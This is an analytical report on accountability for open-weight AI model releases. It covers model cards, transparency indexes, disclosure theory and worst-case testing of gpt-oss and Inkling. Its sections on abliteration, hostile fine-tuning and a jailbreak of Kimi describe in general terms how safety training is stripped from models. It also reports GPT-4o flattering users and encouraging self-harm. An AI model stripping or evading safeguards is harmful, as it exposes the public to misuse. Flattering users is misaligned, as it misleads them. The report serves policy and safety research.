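# Accountability without liability for open AI model releases: disclosure, incident reporting and reputation

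## What does accountability without damages mean for an open model?

An AI model like those behind chatbots is, in practice, a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer trains the model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model does well on its training material. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Some companies, such as Anthropic with Claude, keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others publish them.

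An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. "Open-source model" is a stricter term for a release that also includes the code and enough information about the training data for others to study and rebuild the model, under a licence that allows free use. People often mix up the two terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that most open models are only open-weight. The difference matters for accountability because an outsider who has only the weights can test what a model does but cannot check the code and data used to build it.

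### From developer to hub to modified copy

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 in the usual way. It trained the model and added safeguards, which are training or filtering intended to make a model refuse harmful requests. It then uploaded the files to Hugging Face, a model hub (a website that hosts models for download), with a model card, the developer's description of the model's uses, tests and limits. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone.

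After that, OpenAI has no part in what happens. A hospital might run one copy unchanged on its own machines. A programmer might fine-tune another (train it further on new data), perhaps for a language the original handles badly. The programmer can then upload this derivative model to the hub, and a stranger can compress it to fit a smaller computer or merge it with another model.

The safeguards often do not survive modification. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, reports that a small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training, and that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken it unintentionally. Other people remove the safeguards on purpose through "abliteration", which means editing a model until it stops refusing. For *Open-weight AI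 models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, CBS News (2026) searched Hugging Face for "abliterated" and found more than 8,000 models. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security firm Mindgard, told the broadcaster that every open-weight model has such a version. He sells protection for AI systems, and a search count is a rough measure, but the practice is plainly common.

Casper and colleagues compare OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with GPT-4o, a closed model that the company served from its own computers. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because existing copies would still run even if the company took the files off the hub.

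*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open models: broader access, greater scope for customisation, local adaptation and use, no way to rescind access, and little ability to monitor or moderate use. There are many stages between a fully closed model and a fully open one, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary at the point where the public can download the model, because people can then modify and share copies without the developer being able to see or influence what they do.

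### What accountability requires

The definition of accountability that fits best here comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament or an audit office, but also a journalist. The actor's obligation to answer to the forum can be legal, informal or even self-imposed.

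The definition is useful mostly for what it excludes. Transparency alone does not qualify, because information can be public without any particular body scrutinising it. An exchange in which the actor cannot face consequences does not qualify either. Bovens admits that scholars dispute this last point, and he sides with those who consider possible consequences essential, though the forum need not punish anyone. By this standard, a model card on a hub becomes part of an accountability relation only when it is read by someone who can demand an answer and impose consequences for a bad one.

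In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens draws a related distinction between accountability as a virtue and accountability as a mechanism. Publishing weights can look like the virtue, because it suggests a willingness to be inspected. The mechanism requires the developer to answer to someone, and a developer can be very open without doing so.

Mindgard's dealings with the Chinese developer Moonshot come close to that. The firm examined Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi 2.6, got past its safeguards within a week, and published what it had found. It says that it alerted Moonshot and heard nothing back, and CBS News had no reply either. So there was a forum of sorts, and it passed judgement, but the developer gave no account of itself and no one could oblige it to. (A closed model might have yielded to the same trick. Its provider could then have changed the model for every user at once.)

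The definition should be applied to model releases with some caution, because Bovens was writing about European public bodies, which have courts and parliaments set over them by design. A private company that releases a model has fewer such forums, and much of its accountability is what he calls "social accountability", to interest groups, clients and the public at large. He doubted that such arrangements always amount to full accountability, because the power to judge and sanction is often missing and the forum is often vague. But he also reports that after the Dutch and British authorities put school inspection reports on the internet, head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves, even though there was little evidence that many parents changed schools or complained because of the reports.

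It can also be hard to identify the actor. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, an outsider cannot easily tell who did what. Within one organisation, a forum can avoid this problem by holding the organisation itself to account. But a derivative model has passed through several organisations and private individuals, often in different countries, some known only by a user name. Tse and colleagues treat it as an open question who bears responsibility when someone modifies a released model for harmful purposes.

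### Consequences other than damages

Damages are money a defendant pays to someone it has harmed, under a judgment or a settlement. The claimant has to show a loss and connect it to something the defendant did. That connection may be hard to show for an open model, because a stranger may have modified the model and it may have run on a computer that keeps no record the developer or the victim can see.

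Bovens's list of consequences includes fines, disciplinary measures and bad publicity as well as civil remedies. Under the EU AI Act, a regulator can fine a developer for failing to disclose. The regulator does not have to identify a victim or show how any harm came about, because the offence is the failure to disclose. An authority can also keep a model out of a market, and a large buyer or a hub can decide on its own to refuse it. Users can leave, and a developer can lose standing with researchers, investors or potential hires. Regulation scholars call criticism, lost users and lost standing together a reputational sanction, a loss that arises without any legal order.

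These consequences can all attach to the developer's own conduct, meaning what it tested, wrote down and chose to publish. All of that happens while the developer still controls the files, so it is more practical to scrutinize than what later happens to millions of copies. The drawbacks are that an injured person receives nothing and that the size of the sanction may be unrelated to the size of the harm.

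### How disclosure is supposed to work

*Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes targeted transparency as a policy in which a government compels companies or agencies to disclose information in a standard format in order to reduce a specific risk. An effective policy sets off an "action cycle". The organisation publishes the information, and people see it, understand it and choose differently because of it. The organisation then notices their changed choices and responds by reducing the risk.

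Restaurant grades in Los Angeles County are a clear example of accountability through disclosure. Since 1997 restaurants there have had to display an A, B or C in the front window, based on an inspector's 100-point checklist. *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) cites research suggesting that hygiene improved and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. Customers see the grade as they choose where to eat, and a manager can see the same evening if the dining room is empty. The grade can therefore become part of the decisions of both those who use it and those who disclose it, which *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) identifies as the most important condition for success.

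Most policies have longer chains, and many fail. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied eighteen American and international policies and judged such policies "frequently ineffective or counterproductive", with information that is often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended readers. Sometimes readers understand the information but use it for a purpose legislators didn't intend. American legislators wanted nutrition labels to reduce heart disease and cancer, but many shoppers wanted to lose weight, so they counted calories and paid less attention to saturated fat.

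Companies can also change their behavior just because they expect people to read what they disclose. Weil and colleagues report that when the law required chemical companies to disclose their toxic emissions, some cut emissions before the public or the press had reacted.

### Where open weights change the chain

Once an open model is published, it can circulate without its documentation. Tse and colleagues note that the original developer's use restrictions do not reliably carry over to derivatives that others upload. Warnings in a model card can be lost in the same way. A person who downloads a compressed copy from a third party may never see the original card, and someone who uses an app built on that copy very likely will not.

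Open weights make a model easier for outsiders to check. Anyone with the skill and the hardware can test it without asking permission, look for bugs and biases, and compare the developer's claims with what the model does. They can use the same tools as an attacker, including changes to the weights. With a closed model, testers normally see only what the provider's service returns, and the provider can shut their account. Few older disclosure systems allowed comparable checks. In *Transparency Policies*, Fung, Graham and colleagues (2007) complained that no one knew how accurate American reports of toxic pollution were, because nobody systematically audited them. But weights do not disclose the training data, the developer's private tests or its reasons for releasing the model, and Tse and colleagues concede that outside scrutiny helps only if people have the skills and coordination to act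 on what they find.

It is doubtful that readers will respond to disclosures as a policymaker would wish. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run open models themselves, describes members who want a model that nobody can withdraw and whose safeguards can be removed, because they object to a company deciding what they may do with it. A frank warning about weak safeguards would make a model more attractive to them. Losing a downloader also hurts a developer less than losing a subscriber, because downloaders usually pay the developer nothing, although a developer that sells hosted access to the same model has more to lose.

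Whether disclosure is enough also depends on the kind of risk. Fung and colleagues argue that transparency suits a problem only where uneven results are acceptable. Their example is leaded petrol, which Congress banned instead of merely requiring labels because it would not accept that children in some communities would go on breathing lead. Uneven results may be tolerable when a model is biased or unreliable, since each careful reader who picks a better one is a gain. They are not tolerable when a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the care of most downloaders does not make up for one who wants that capability. In that case, disclosure can help only if it reaches someone with power over the release, such as a regulator, or leads the developer to reconsider before publishing the model.

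Developers of open models also get little feedback from users' choices. Fung and colleagues warn that transparency fails when companies cannot tell that customers have changed their choices, or why. A closed provider can see usage fall after bad news, but Kapoor and colleagues observe that, by default, developers of open models do not see their models in use. They have download counts, but these do not explain users' choices and miss copies shared elsewhere. Developers will probably notice public criticism or a regulator's letter more reliably than changes in users' choices.

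When the message does arrive, the developer can do little about the model in question. It can publish a corrected version, but this helps only those who choose to install it. For its next model, it can still decide whether to publish the weights, when, under which licence and after which tests. The chemical companies' short cut therefore matters more for open models than it did for chemicals, because a sanction can change a release only if the developer foresees it.

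Several mechanisms might supply a forum or a consequence. Developers write model cards and risk reports, and they can attach records, such as cryptographic signatures and component lists, that let downloaders verify what a model is and where it came from. Laws in the European Union, the United States and China require some developers to publish information, and some of these laws also require reports of serious incidents. Other mechanisms outside the law include public criticism and the choices of users, buyers, hubs and independent testers.

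## What do model cards for open models tell their readers?

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). According to Chae and colleagues, Hugging Face adopted the format after its inventors moved there, and made the model card the README file, the page a visitor sees on opening a model's repository. The file starts with a header containing metadata such as the licence, written in YAML, a plain-text format that software can read. Below that the developer writes ordinary text.

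A model card usually describes the model, its intended and unsuitable uses, its training data, how to run it, its test results, its biases, risks and limitations, and its licence. The section on bias, risks and limitations is optional in the standard templates, and Chae and colleagues note that developers often write little in it. This is unfortunate, because anyone who wanted to hold a developer to account would turn to that section first.

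### What 500 popular cards contain

On 11 January 2026, Chae and colleagues examined the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. Of these models, 498 (99.6%) had a card. They found an explicit licence for 425 models (85.0%), what they call safety-specific fields for 376 (75.2%), and an acceptable use policy, the developer's list of forbidden uses, for only 106 (21.2%).

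The 75.2% probably overstates how many cards contain safety content. The researchers searched the cards for keywords in twelve risk categories, which they took from guidance by the American standards agency NIST. They found that 288 cards matched keywords for information security, 256 for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers, and 183 for harmful bias. It would be surprising if half of all popular open models came with a discussion of weapons of mass destruction, and the keyword list suggests that they don't. Any word that begins with "capabilit" counts towards the weapons category, while "capabilities" and "availability" both count towards security. A card that mentions a model's "reasoning capabilities" is therefore counted in both categories even if it doesn't discuss safety.

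The keyword search can also miss real disclosures. Chae and colleagues propose a better card, discussed below, and one entry they give as a good example, "Refuses 95% of direct requests, provides alternative", contains none of their keywords.

A count like this is more reliable for identifying cards that omit safety than for identifying cards that discuss it in substance. A card that contains no word from so broad a list very probably has no meaningful safety section. If the 75.2% rests on the keyword search, as it seems to, the firmest result is that about a quarter of the most popular open models came with nothing on safety.

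The researchers also compared the full text of the cards. They converted each card into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used an algorithm to group similar cards. Several developers' cards formed their own groups, while the rest were widely scattered. This is better evidence than the keyword counts that a card's content follows its developer's habits, because the method does not use the word list. The keyword counts also support this conclusion, with many hits in Meta's and Google's cards and few in those of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

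Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and the keyword counts for its documentation. They fitted several kinds of curve, and R-squared, the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, stayed below 0.01. The method may partly explain this, because a noisy measure of documentation weakens any correlation, and a sample of popular models leaves out the obscure ones, where a difference might show. *Mapping Transparency of Open-Source AI Models* (Li, Kang and Jiang, 2025) examined thousands of Hugging Face repositories and found that most models had minimal information and a small minority had comprehensive documentation. Still, if downloaders rewarded good cards, the top 500 models should show some sign of it. Chae and colleagues conclude that demand does not drive documentation. One snapshot cannot prove that, but the result is what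 one would expect if the action cycle lacked the step in which readers change their choices.

### Acceptable use policies as documentation

The policies for Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek, Qwen and Stable Diffusion all forbid unlawful, harmful and deceptive uses. Their other restrictions differ. For example, DeepSeek restricts military use, and the Stable Diffusion licence restricts some medical and legal uses. Readers can learn from such a list what worried the developer or its lawyers, but only a test can show whether the model would comply with a forbidden request.

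The 21.2% figure would nearly double if it counted Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues left it out because neither the model cards nor the licence terms refer to it. That seems right here, since people reading the card would not learn about the policy.

Even a policy that readers see may not bind anyone. Of the 500 models, 61.4% carry permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which give anyone broad rights to use the work. Chae and colleagues argue that a separate list of forbidden uses conflicts with that grant, which may take precedence. They add that American courts have been sceptical of terms that a company links to without making sure users notice them.

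### What companies disclose outside the card

A developer can also publish information in technical reports, on its website or in filings, so a model card with little information does not prove secrecy. The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers all of these sources. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored the flagship models of 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator on which the company had disclosed enough. The mean score was just under 41.

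Open developers scored higher than closed ones on average, but their scores varied widely. IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs averaged 81, and IBM's 95 was the highest score in the Index's history. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far better known, averaged 30. The gap between the two groups is widest on the subjects that matter most once the developer no longer controls the model.

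| Company (model) | The model itself | Risks | Mitigations | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (Granite 3.3) | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs (Jamba 1.6) | 75% | 60% | 60% | 71% |
| DeepSeek (R1) | 75% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Meta (Llama 4) | 75% | 20% | 0% | 29% |
| Alibaba (Qwen 3) | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the shares of indicators that each company satisfied, according to Wan and colleagues. Each column covers only four to seven indicators, so a single disclosure can move a figure by 14 to 25 points, but the pattern is still clear. All five companies describe the model itself fairly well. They lose little by doing so, because anyone who downloads the files can work out much of the model's size and architecture. The three better-known developers disclose little or nothing about risks and what they did to reduce them, which a downloader cannot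 work out from the weights.

DeepSeek and Alibaba submitted no reports, so the Index team searched for their disclosures with the help of a Chinese speaker and an AI agent, and sent each company its provisional scores. The team may have missed some disclosures, but a downloader looking for them would probably have missed them too.

The fall since 2024 is harder to interpret because the researchers rewrote the test. The mean dropped from 58. Meta lost 29 points, about half its score, and Mistral lost 37, more than two-thirds. Of the 100 indicators in the new test, 55 were new, 36 were altered and nine stayed the same. Some became stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now it has to list those it specifically trained for. Mistral's fall also isn't evidence about open releases, because the model scored in 2025 was Medium 3,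 a closed model.

Meta's fall is harder to explain away, because Meta submitted its own report, on an open-weight model, and Amazon, Anthropic and Google faced the same new questions and lost between two and six points. Some drops in disclosure also do not depend on the questions. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but withheld both in 2025, when it finished near the top. No later edition has settled whether the decline is real. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported the 2025 results as current.

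A different list of questions can give a very different impression. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores 39 models on 21 documentation questions drawn from the EU AI Act. The mean score was 26.9 out of 42, or 64%. Apertus 70B, which its Swiss developers designed with the Act in mind, scored highest, with 38. Two small Llama 3.2 models from Meta each scored 31, which put them in the top ten. Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral 8x7B, a derivative of a Mistral model, scored lowest, with 18.

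The Index comes closer than a model card to what Bovens calls a forum, because its researchers question companies and publish a judgement. The questions have had some effect, and for the 2024 edition companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. But the researchers cannot compel companies to answer. Stanford CRFM, which runs the Index, reports in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that 74% of the companies it contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined, and one company said its team was too busy.

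### Why developers write vague cards

Scores and counts don't explain why developers write so little about risk. In *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) put this question to 17 people in the United States and the European Union who had documented generative models on Hugging Face or GitHub. Most fine-tuned existing models, and two had worked on foundation models. The interviews show how developers decide what to write about risk, but there are too few to establish how common each reason is. The study also leaves out developers in China, who make some of the most popular open models.

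Several developers doubted that anyone reads the risk sections. One had documented ethical considerations at length but never received any feedback on the part about bias and limitations. Another developer's team had removed opted-out material from its training data and tried to provoke the model into offensive output. That developer found that people approved of the risk section but didn't think it was necessary. A developer who publishes creative-writing models said that his users skip the card and ask him questions on the chat platform Discord.

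Others did not know how to measure the risks. One team tested its model for bias on FairFace, an established set of face images, because it was easy to add to the code and allowed comparison with other models. It did not test for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) because it rarely saw other companies do so. A developer at a university said that model builders often have no training in safety evaluation and "don't really know where to start". Methods exist for at least some of these risks, as Tang and colleagues point out, but a developer who does not know about them will write a general warning instead.

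Developers also had commercial reasons to disclose less. One, at a start-up that sells efficient models, thought it was technically possible to measure hallucination and bias, but his company put efficiency first. Another asked, "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". Some also withheld information about their training data because they feared legal trouble or helping competitors.

It can also be unclear whose job it is to test for problems and report them. One developer saw no need to report a bias that came from a public dataset, believing that everyone already knew about it, and guessed that somebody else was checking. This is an example of the problem of many hands, since each developer in the chain can assume that the maker of the original model, or the company that finally uses it, will do the testing.

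### One card, field by field

Tang and colleagues reprint a model card written by one of their interviewees, with the names removed and some sentences reworded. It is typical of the minimal cards they found. The table marks which parts a downloader could use.

| Part of the card | What the developer wrote | Is it of use? |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | An "enhanced version" of a base model from a named team | Partly: the reader learns the parent, but not what the developer changed |
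| Training data | The number of datasets, and details that the researchers removed | Impossible to mark |
| Intended use | No section, only a warning that the model is unsuitable for under-18s | Barely |
| Running the model | A code example | Yes |
| Test results | Nothing | No |
| Limitations and biases | One sentence: like all large language models, it may show biases related to demographics, professions and cultures | No |
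| Licence | The name and version of a research licence | Yes |
| Contact | The company to write to | Yes |

A reader of this card can run the model and knows the terms of use, but cannot judge whether the model is fit for a given job. The sentence on limitations would be true of any language model on the hub, so it gives no reason to choose or avoid this one. It would probably still count as safety content in a keyword search.

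A second card in the study has a longer risk section, which lists hateful or sexual content, disclosure of personal information, stereotypes and errors as things the model may produce. It has the same defect, since the developer does not state how often any of this happens or under what conditions.

The third card, for a model that accepts images, is different. Its developers tested for bias by showing the model pictures of people and asking it to write each person's résumé, dating profile or an account of their recent arrest. They then analysed how the wording varied with gender and race, and reported how accurately the model classified people by gender, race and age. They also wrote that the model gives medical diagnoses when asked, which a hospital could act on, and that after repeated attempts it tends to jump to conclusions that reinforce stereotypes. Tang and colleagues attribute the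 difference to organisational support, which gave developers access to specialists. A developer at one company recalled that the ethics team had helped to write the risk section, the only part of the card that the developers did not write themselves.

### Would a longer form help?

Chae and colleagues propose replacing the loose risk section with a detailed "safety card" for open-weight models. The card gives the model's identity and intended uses, then its heritage, meaning the earlier models it descends from and any others that shaped it indirectly by generating its training data or grading its answers. This heritage is useful to know because a model can pick up another model's refusal habits without sharing any of its weights, and the model files do not reveal this influence. The developer then states how it trained the model to behave safely and whether people or other AI systems supplied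 the feedback.

The main part of the form records observed behaviour. The developer notes what the model did when testers asked for something harmful directly, in rephrased requests, through role-play and over several turns of conversation. The developer also gives the size of the test set, the date, and whether people or another model judged the answers. Other fields cover how much effort it takes to remove the safeguards, known failures and what nobody has tested. The form ends with an instruction for makers of derivative models to update or replace the card.

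Some of these fields would make it harder for developers to be vague. They couldn't fill in a field for test set size with "may generate harmful content", and readers would notice an empty field more easily than a missing paragraph. The fields would also give developers who don't know where to start a list of things to try.

Other fields in the form would still allow uninformative answers. Many are boxes to tick, such as one confirming that the model resists role-play tricks. Without the number of attempts and successes, a tick is no more informative than a disclaimer, and developers are asked for those figures only if they ran a detailed test. The section on safety benchmarks is optional, and the rest is only "strongly recommended". The developer of the minimal card above could paste its one sentence on bias under "Known failure modes (be specific)".

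The Index gives some idea of how companies respond to detailed questions. Wan and colleagues found that 9 of the 13 companies disclosed which risks they had considered, but only four had tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM disclosed enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. Companies answered questions much more readily when they needed only a list than when they needed an experiment. A longer model card would probably produce the same pattern.

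Model cards can also be too long. Chae and colleagues acknowledge the research on disclosure rules that overwhelm consumers, but reply that model card readers are technically capable and can cope with more. Yet one such reader, an active Hugging Face contributor in the study by Tang and colleagues, complained that with existing cards "you literally have to read a full, a very long page".

More fields would therefore help developers who are willing but unsure, but would do little about those who have no specialists, no time or no wish to publish bad news. Chae and colleagues accept that developers will describe their own models favourably, and suggest outside audits and checks by the hubs. Open weights make such checks easier, provided the developer also publishes the prompts and code behind its claims, so that outsiders can run the same test on the same files. Only two of the 13 companies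 in the Index, IBM and AI21 Labs, published the prompts and code for their capability tests, and both publish their weights.

### Release notes and known weaknesses

A model card describes a model as it was at release, but people find new faults afterwards. Software developers deal with this through release notes, which explain what is different in a new version, and a changelog, which lists those changes over time. The developer of an open model cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded, so a public note may be the only way for someone running an old copy to learn what is wrong with it.

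The entries in the proposed safety card suggest what a useful note would contain. For the model that gives medical diagnoses, the developers should identify the exact version they tested, since the result may not hold for any other. They should describe the kind of request that triggers the behaviour, and report how many prompts they tried, how often the model gave a diagnosis, who judged the answers and when. They should state whether they checked fine-tuned or compressed copies, and what users can do about the problem, such as installing a newer version, filtering the output or keeping the model away from patients. They should also date the note and give an address for further reports.

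Notes like this are of little use if people can't tell which version they have. Wan and colleagues found that all 13 companies publish a changelog, but six, including DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral, have not disclosed how they number and retire versions. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of how companies disclose changes to models after release, gives nine providers an average of 44% of the available points, with OpenAI scoring highest and Meta lowest.

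The same study examined seven hosts, companies that run models on their own computers for paying customers. Six met three of its four criteria. The hosts mostly failed to disclose in full whether they had altered the model, such as by quantization (storing the weights with less precision to save memory), and whether the original developer had changed it. A customer of such a host might read the right model card and still be using a somewhat different model from the one it describes.

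## How should a release disclose the risks that remain and how easily safeguards come off?

The safety scores on a model card describe the files as the developer published them. They no longer apply once someone alters a downloaded copy, which may then behave quite differently.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI measured how much removing its safeguards could change its test results. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave the model written questions about creating biological threats. The safety-trained version scored zero because it refused to answer. They then altered a copy so that it stopped refusing, and trained it further in biology. That copy scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%. A model card that reported only the zero would have been accurate, but it would have misled readers about what an attacker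 could do with the model.

Safety scores for the unaltered model are still useful to a company that builds a chatbot on it, since the company's customers won't be altering the weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that the company's open-weight model Inkling scores 78% on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, a test of how models handle dangerous requests, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 36%. But someone who strips the safeguards from both models probably removes most of that difference too. The altered gpt-oss refused almost nothing, and some models refuse very little even before anyone alters them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks in one outside test.

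### What a test for open weights has to add

Tse and colleagues argue that a developer should judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced person could get from it after further training. Ordinary tests, which score a model's answers to questions, show only the minimum a malicious user could get from it. Testers get closer to the maximum by modifying the model themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the same position on malicious fine-tuning, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

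A developer should test the model with its refusals removed, which reveals what it can already do, and again after hostile fine-tuning, which may add new capabilities. Reporting these results separately helps because the two changes require different amounts of expertise. The fine-tuning test is needed even if the typical wrongdoer is no expert in training models because, as Tse and colleagues explain, a professional team can make an unsafe version and publish it for ordinary users to download.

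The developer should also disclose how much effort the changes took, because "tamper-resistant" means little without a figure. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers who design defences often report that they withstand thousands of hostile training examples, but when other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best have lasted only several hundred training steps. They add that even if a defence holds for thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break it.

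Researchers have no agreed unit for this effort and may measure it in training steps, computing power, amount of text or working time. Money and working hours are probably the most useful to a regulator or a hub, though a dollar figure goes out of date as computing gets cheaper. It can also leave out the work of collecting suitable training data, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

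A result for a small model may not hold for a larger one in the same family. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues tested two model families and found that the difference in dangerous capabilities between the safeguarded and modified versions of a model grew with model size.

Finally, the developer has to compare its model with what people can already download, because a capability freely available elsewhere adds little risk. This comparison of marginal risk has become the main argument for releasing a model, but it has a flaw, discussed below.

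### How many developers do this

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the American research institute RAND, argue that existing evaluation practices mostly assume a closed model and miss the risks peculiar to open weights. They propose "proportional evaluation" to correct this. They also reviewed the evaluation practices for 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and found that only one family met all four of their criteria (PE1 to PE4) and most met none.

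This agrees with the finding of Casper and colleagues, who knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it under hostile fine-tuning before release. The two findings aren't fully independent, since Stephen Casper co-wrote both works. Both also predate Inkling.

The RAND count gives every family the same weight, so it does not show that 36 families are dangerous. A model far behind the best ones may not need such expensive tests. Tse and colleagues propose simplified evaluation for models well below the closed frontier, and the most intensive testing and outside audits only for open models that exceed it. Still, if most families meet none of the criteria, their developers are mostly using the tests they would use for a closed model instead of fitting the tests to the risk.

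### OpenAI's attack on its own model

The gpt-oss study is the most detailed public example of a worst-case test. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it a good deal further. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's own training methods to make versions of the model that were as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

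They then compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They used o3 to represent what an attacker might already get by tricking a closed service. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it for that task. On four more tests that the non-profit SecureBio helped run, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved little. The altered model still scored below o3 on hacking puzzles, and no model completed any of the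 simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) answers two questions about the risks of release. The first is whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High", which in biology is the level at which OpenAI believes a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that an attacker could not. The second is whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI concluded that it would not, because another open model already scored about as well on most tests.

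That second answer depends on which versions one compares. It holds for the original gpt-oss, without web browsing, compared with the other models as released. The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in the study, but its lead is probably exaggerated because the researchers did not alter the other models in the same way. They acknowledge that this underestimates what those models could do at worst. An attacker choosing between models would want to know how an altered gpt-oss compares with an altered Kimi or Qwen, but nobody measured this.

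The absolute scores may instead be too low. Wallace and colleagues warn that their training data was small and patchy, their tools were simple, and a better set-up might have got more out of the model. They also report that OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology-related material in the training data as a safeguard, but gpt-oss was, disappointingly, about as good at biology as o4-mini, a comparable model trained without that reduction. Developers seldom publish this kind of information. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit how much data a developer filtered out, which makes it hard to compare attempts.

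### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI also let outsiders examine its method before the release. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR's table lists eight as adopted and one of the six most urgent as only partly addressed.

In that one, METR wanted OpenAI to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them or explain its reasoning. This weakens the comparison with o3. According to METR, o3 had already beaten expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and OpenAI still placed it below High. Readers learn that gpt-oss is mostly weaker than a model OpenAI considers acceptable, but they cannot check where the limit is.

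The review was narrow in other ways too. OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also did not consider actors better funded than the one OpenAI had imagined, and it gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions stayed the same.

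Despite these limits, the arrangement meets some of Bovens's requirements for accountability. METR could ask questions, OpenAI had to give reasons for rejecting recommendations, and the public could read METR's judgement. But OpenAI chose the forum and set its terms, and METR could impose no consequence beyond publishing its remaining concerns.

### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on 15 July 2026. Two weeks later, its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explained the decision in more detail and described internal tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities. The outside testers covered a wider range of risks than the gpt-oss study. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users. FAR.AI tested for help with cyberattacks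 and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It recognised that a model can add to the danger without being more capable than others, for instance if it is easier to use or customise, or accepts images and sound. Benchmark scores alone would not show this. Hardware also affects the risk, since even the compressed version of Inkling needs at least four high-end Nvidia B300 processors and so can't run on a home computer. However, anyone can use it through companies that host it.

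The model card contains much less. In it, Thinking Machines Lab says that it tested versions with refusals suppressed, but gives no scores for them. It does give scores for the model as shipped, including 98.6% on StrongREJECT, another test of harmful requests. All nine models in its comparison scored between 98.0% and 99.8% on that test, so it hardly distinguishes between them. The card also does not define "material uplift".

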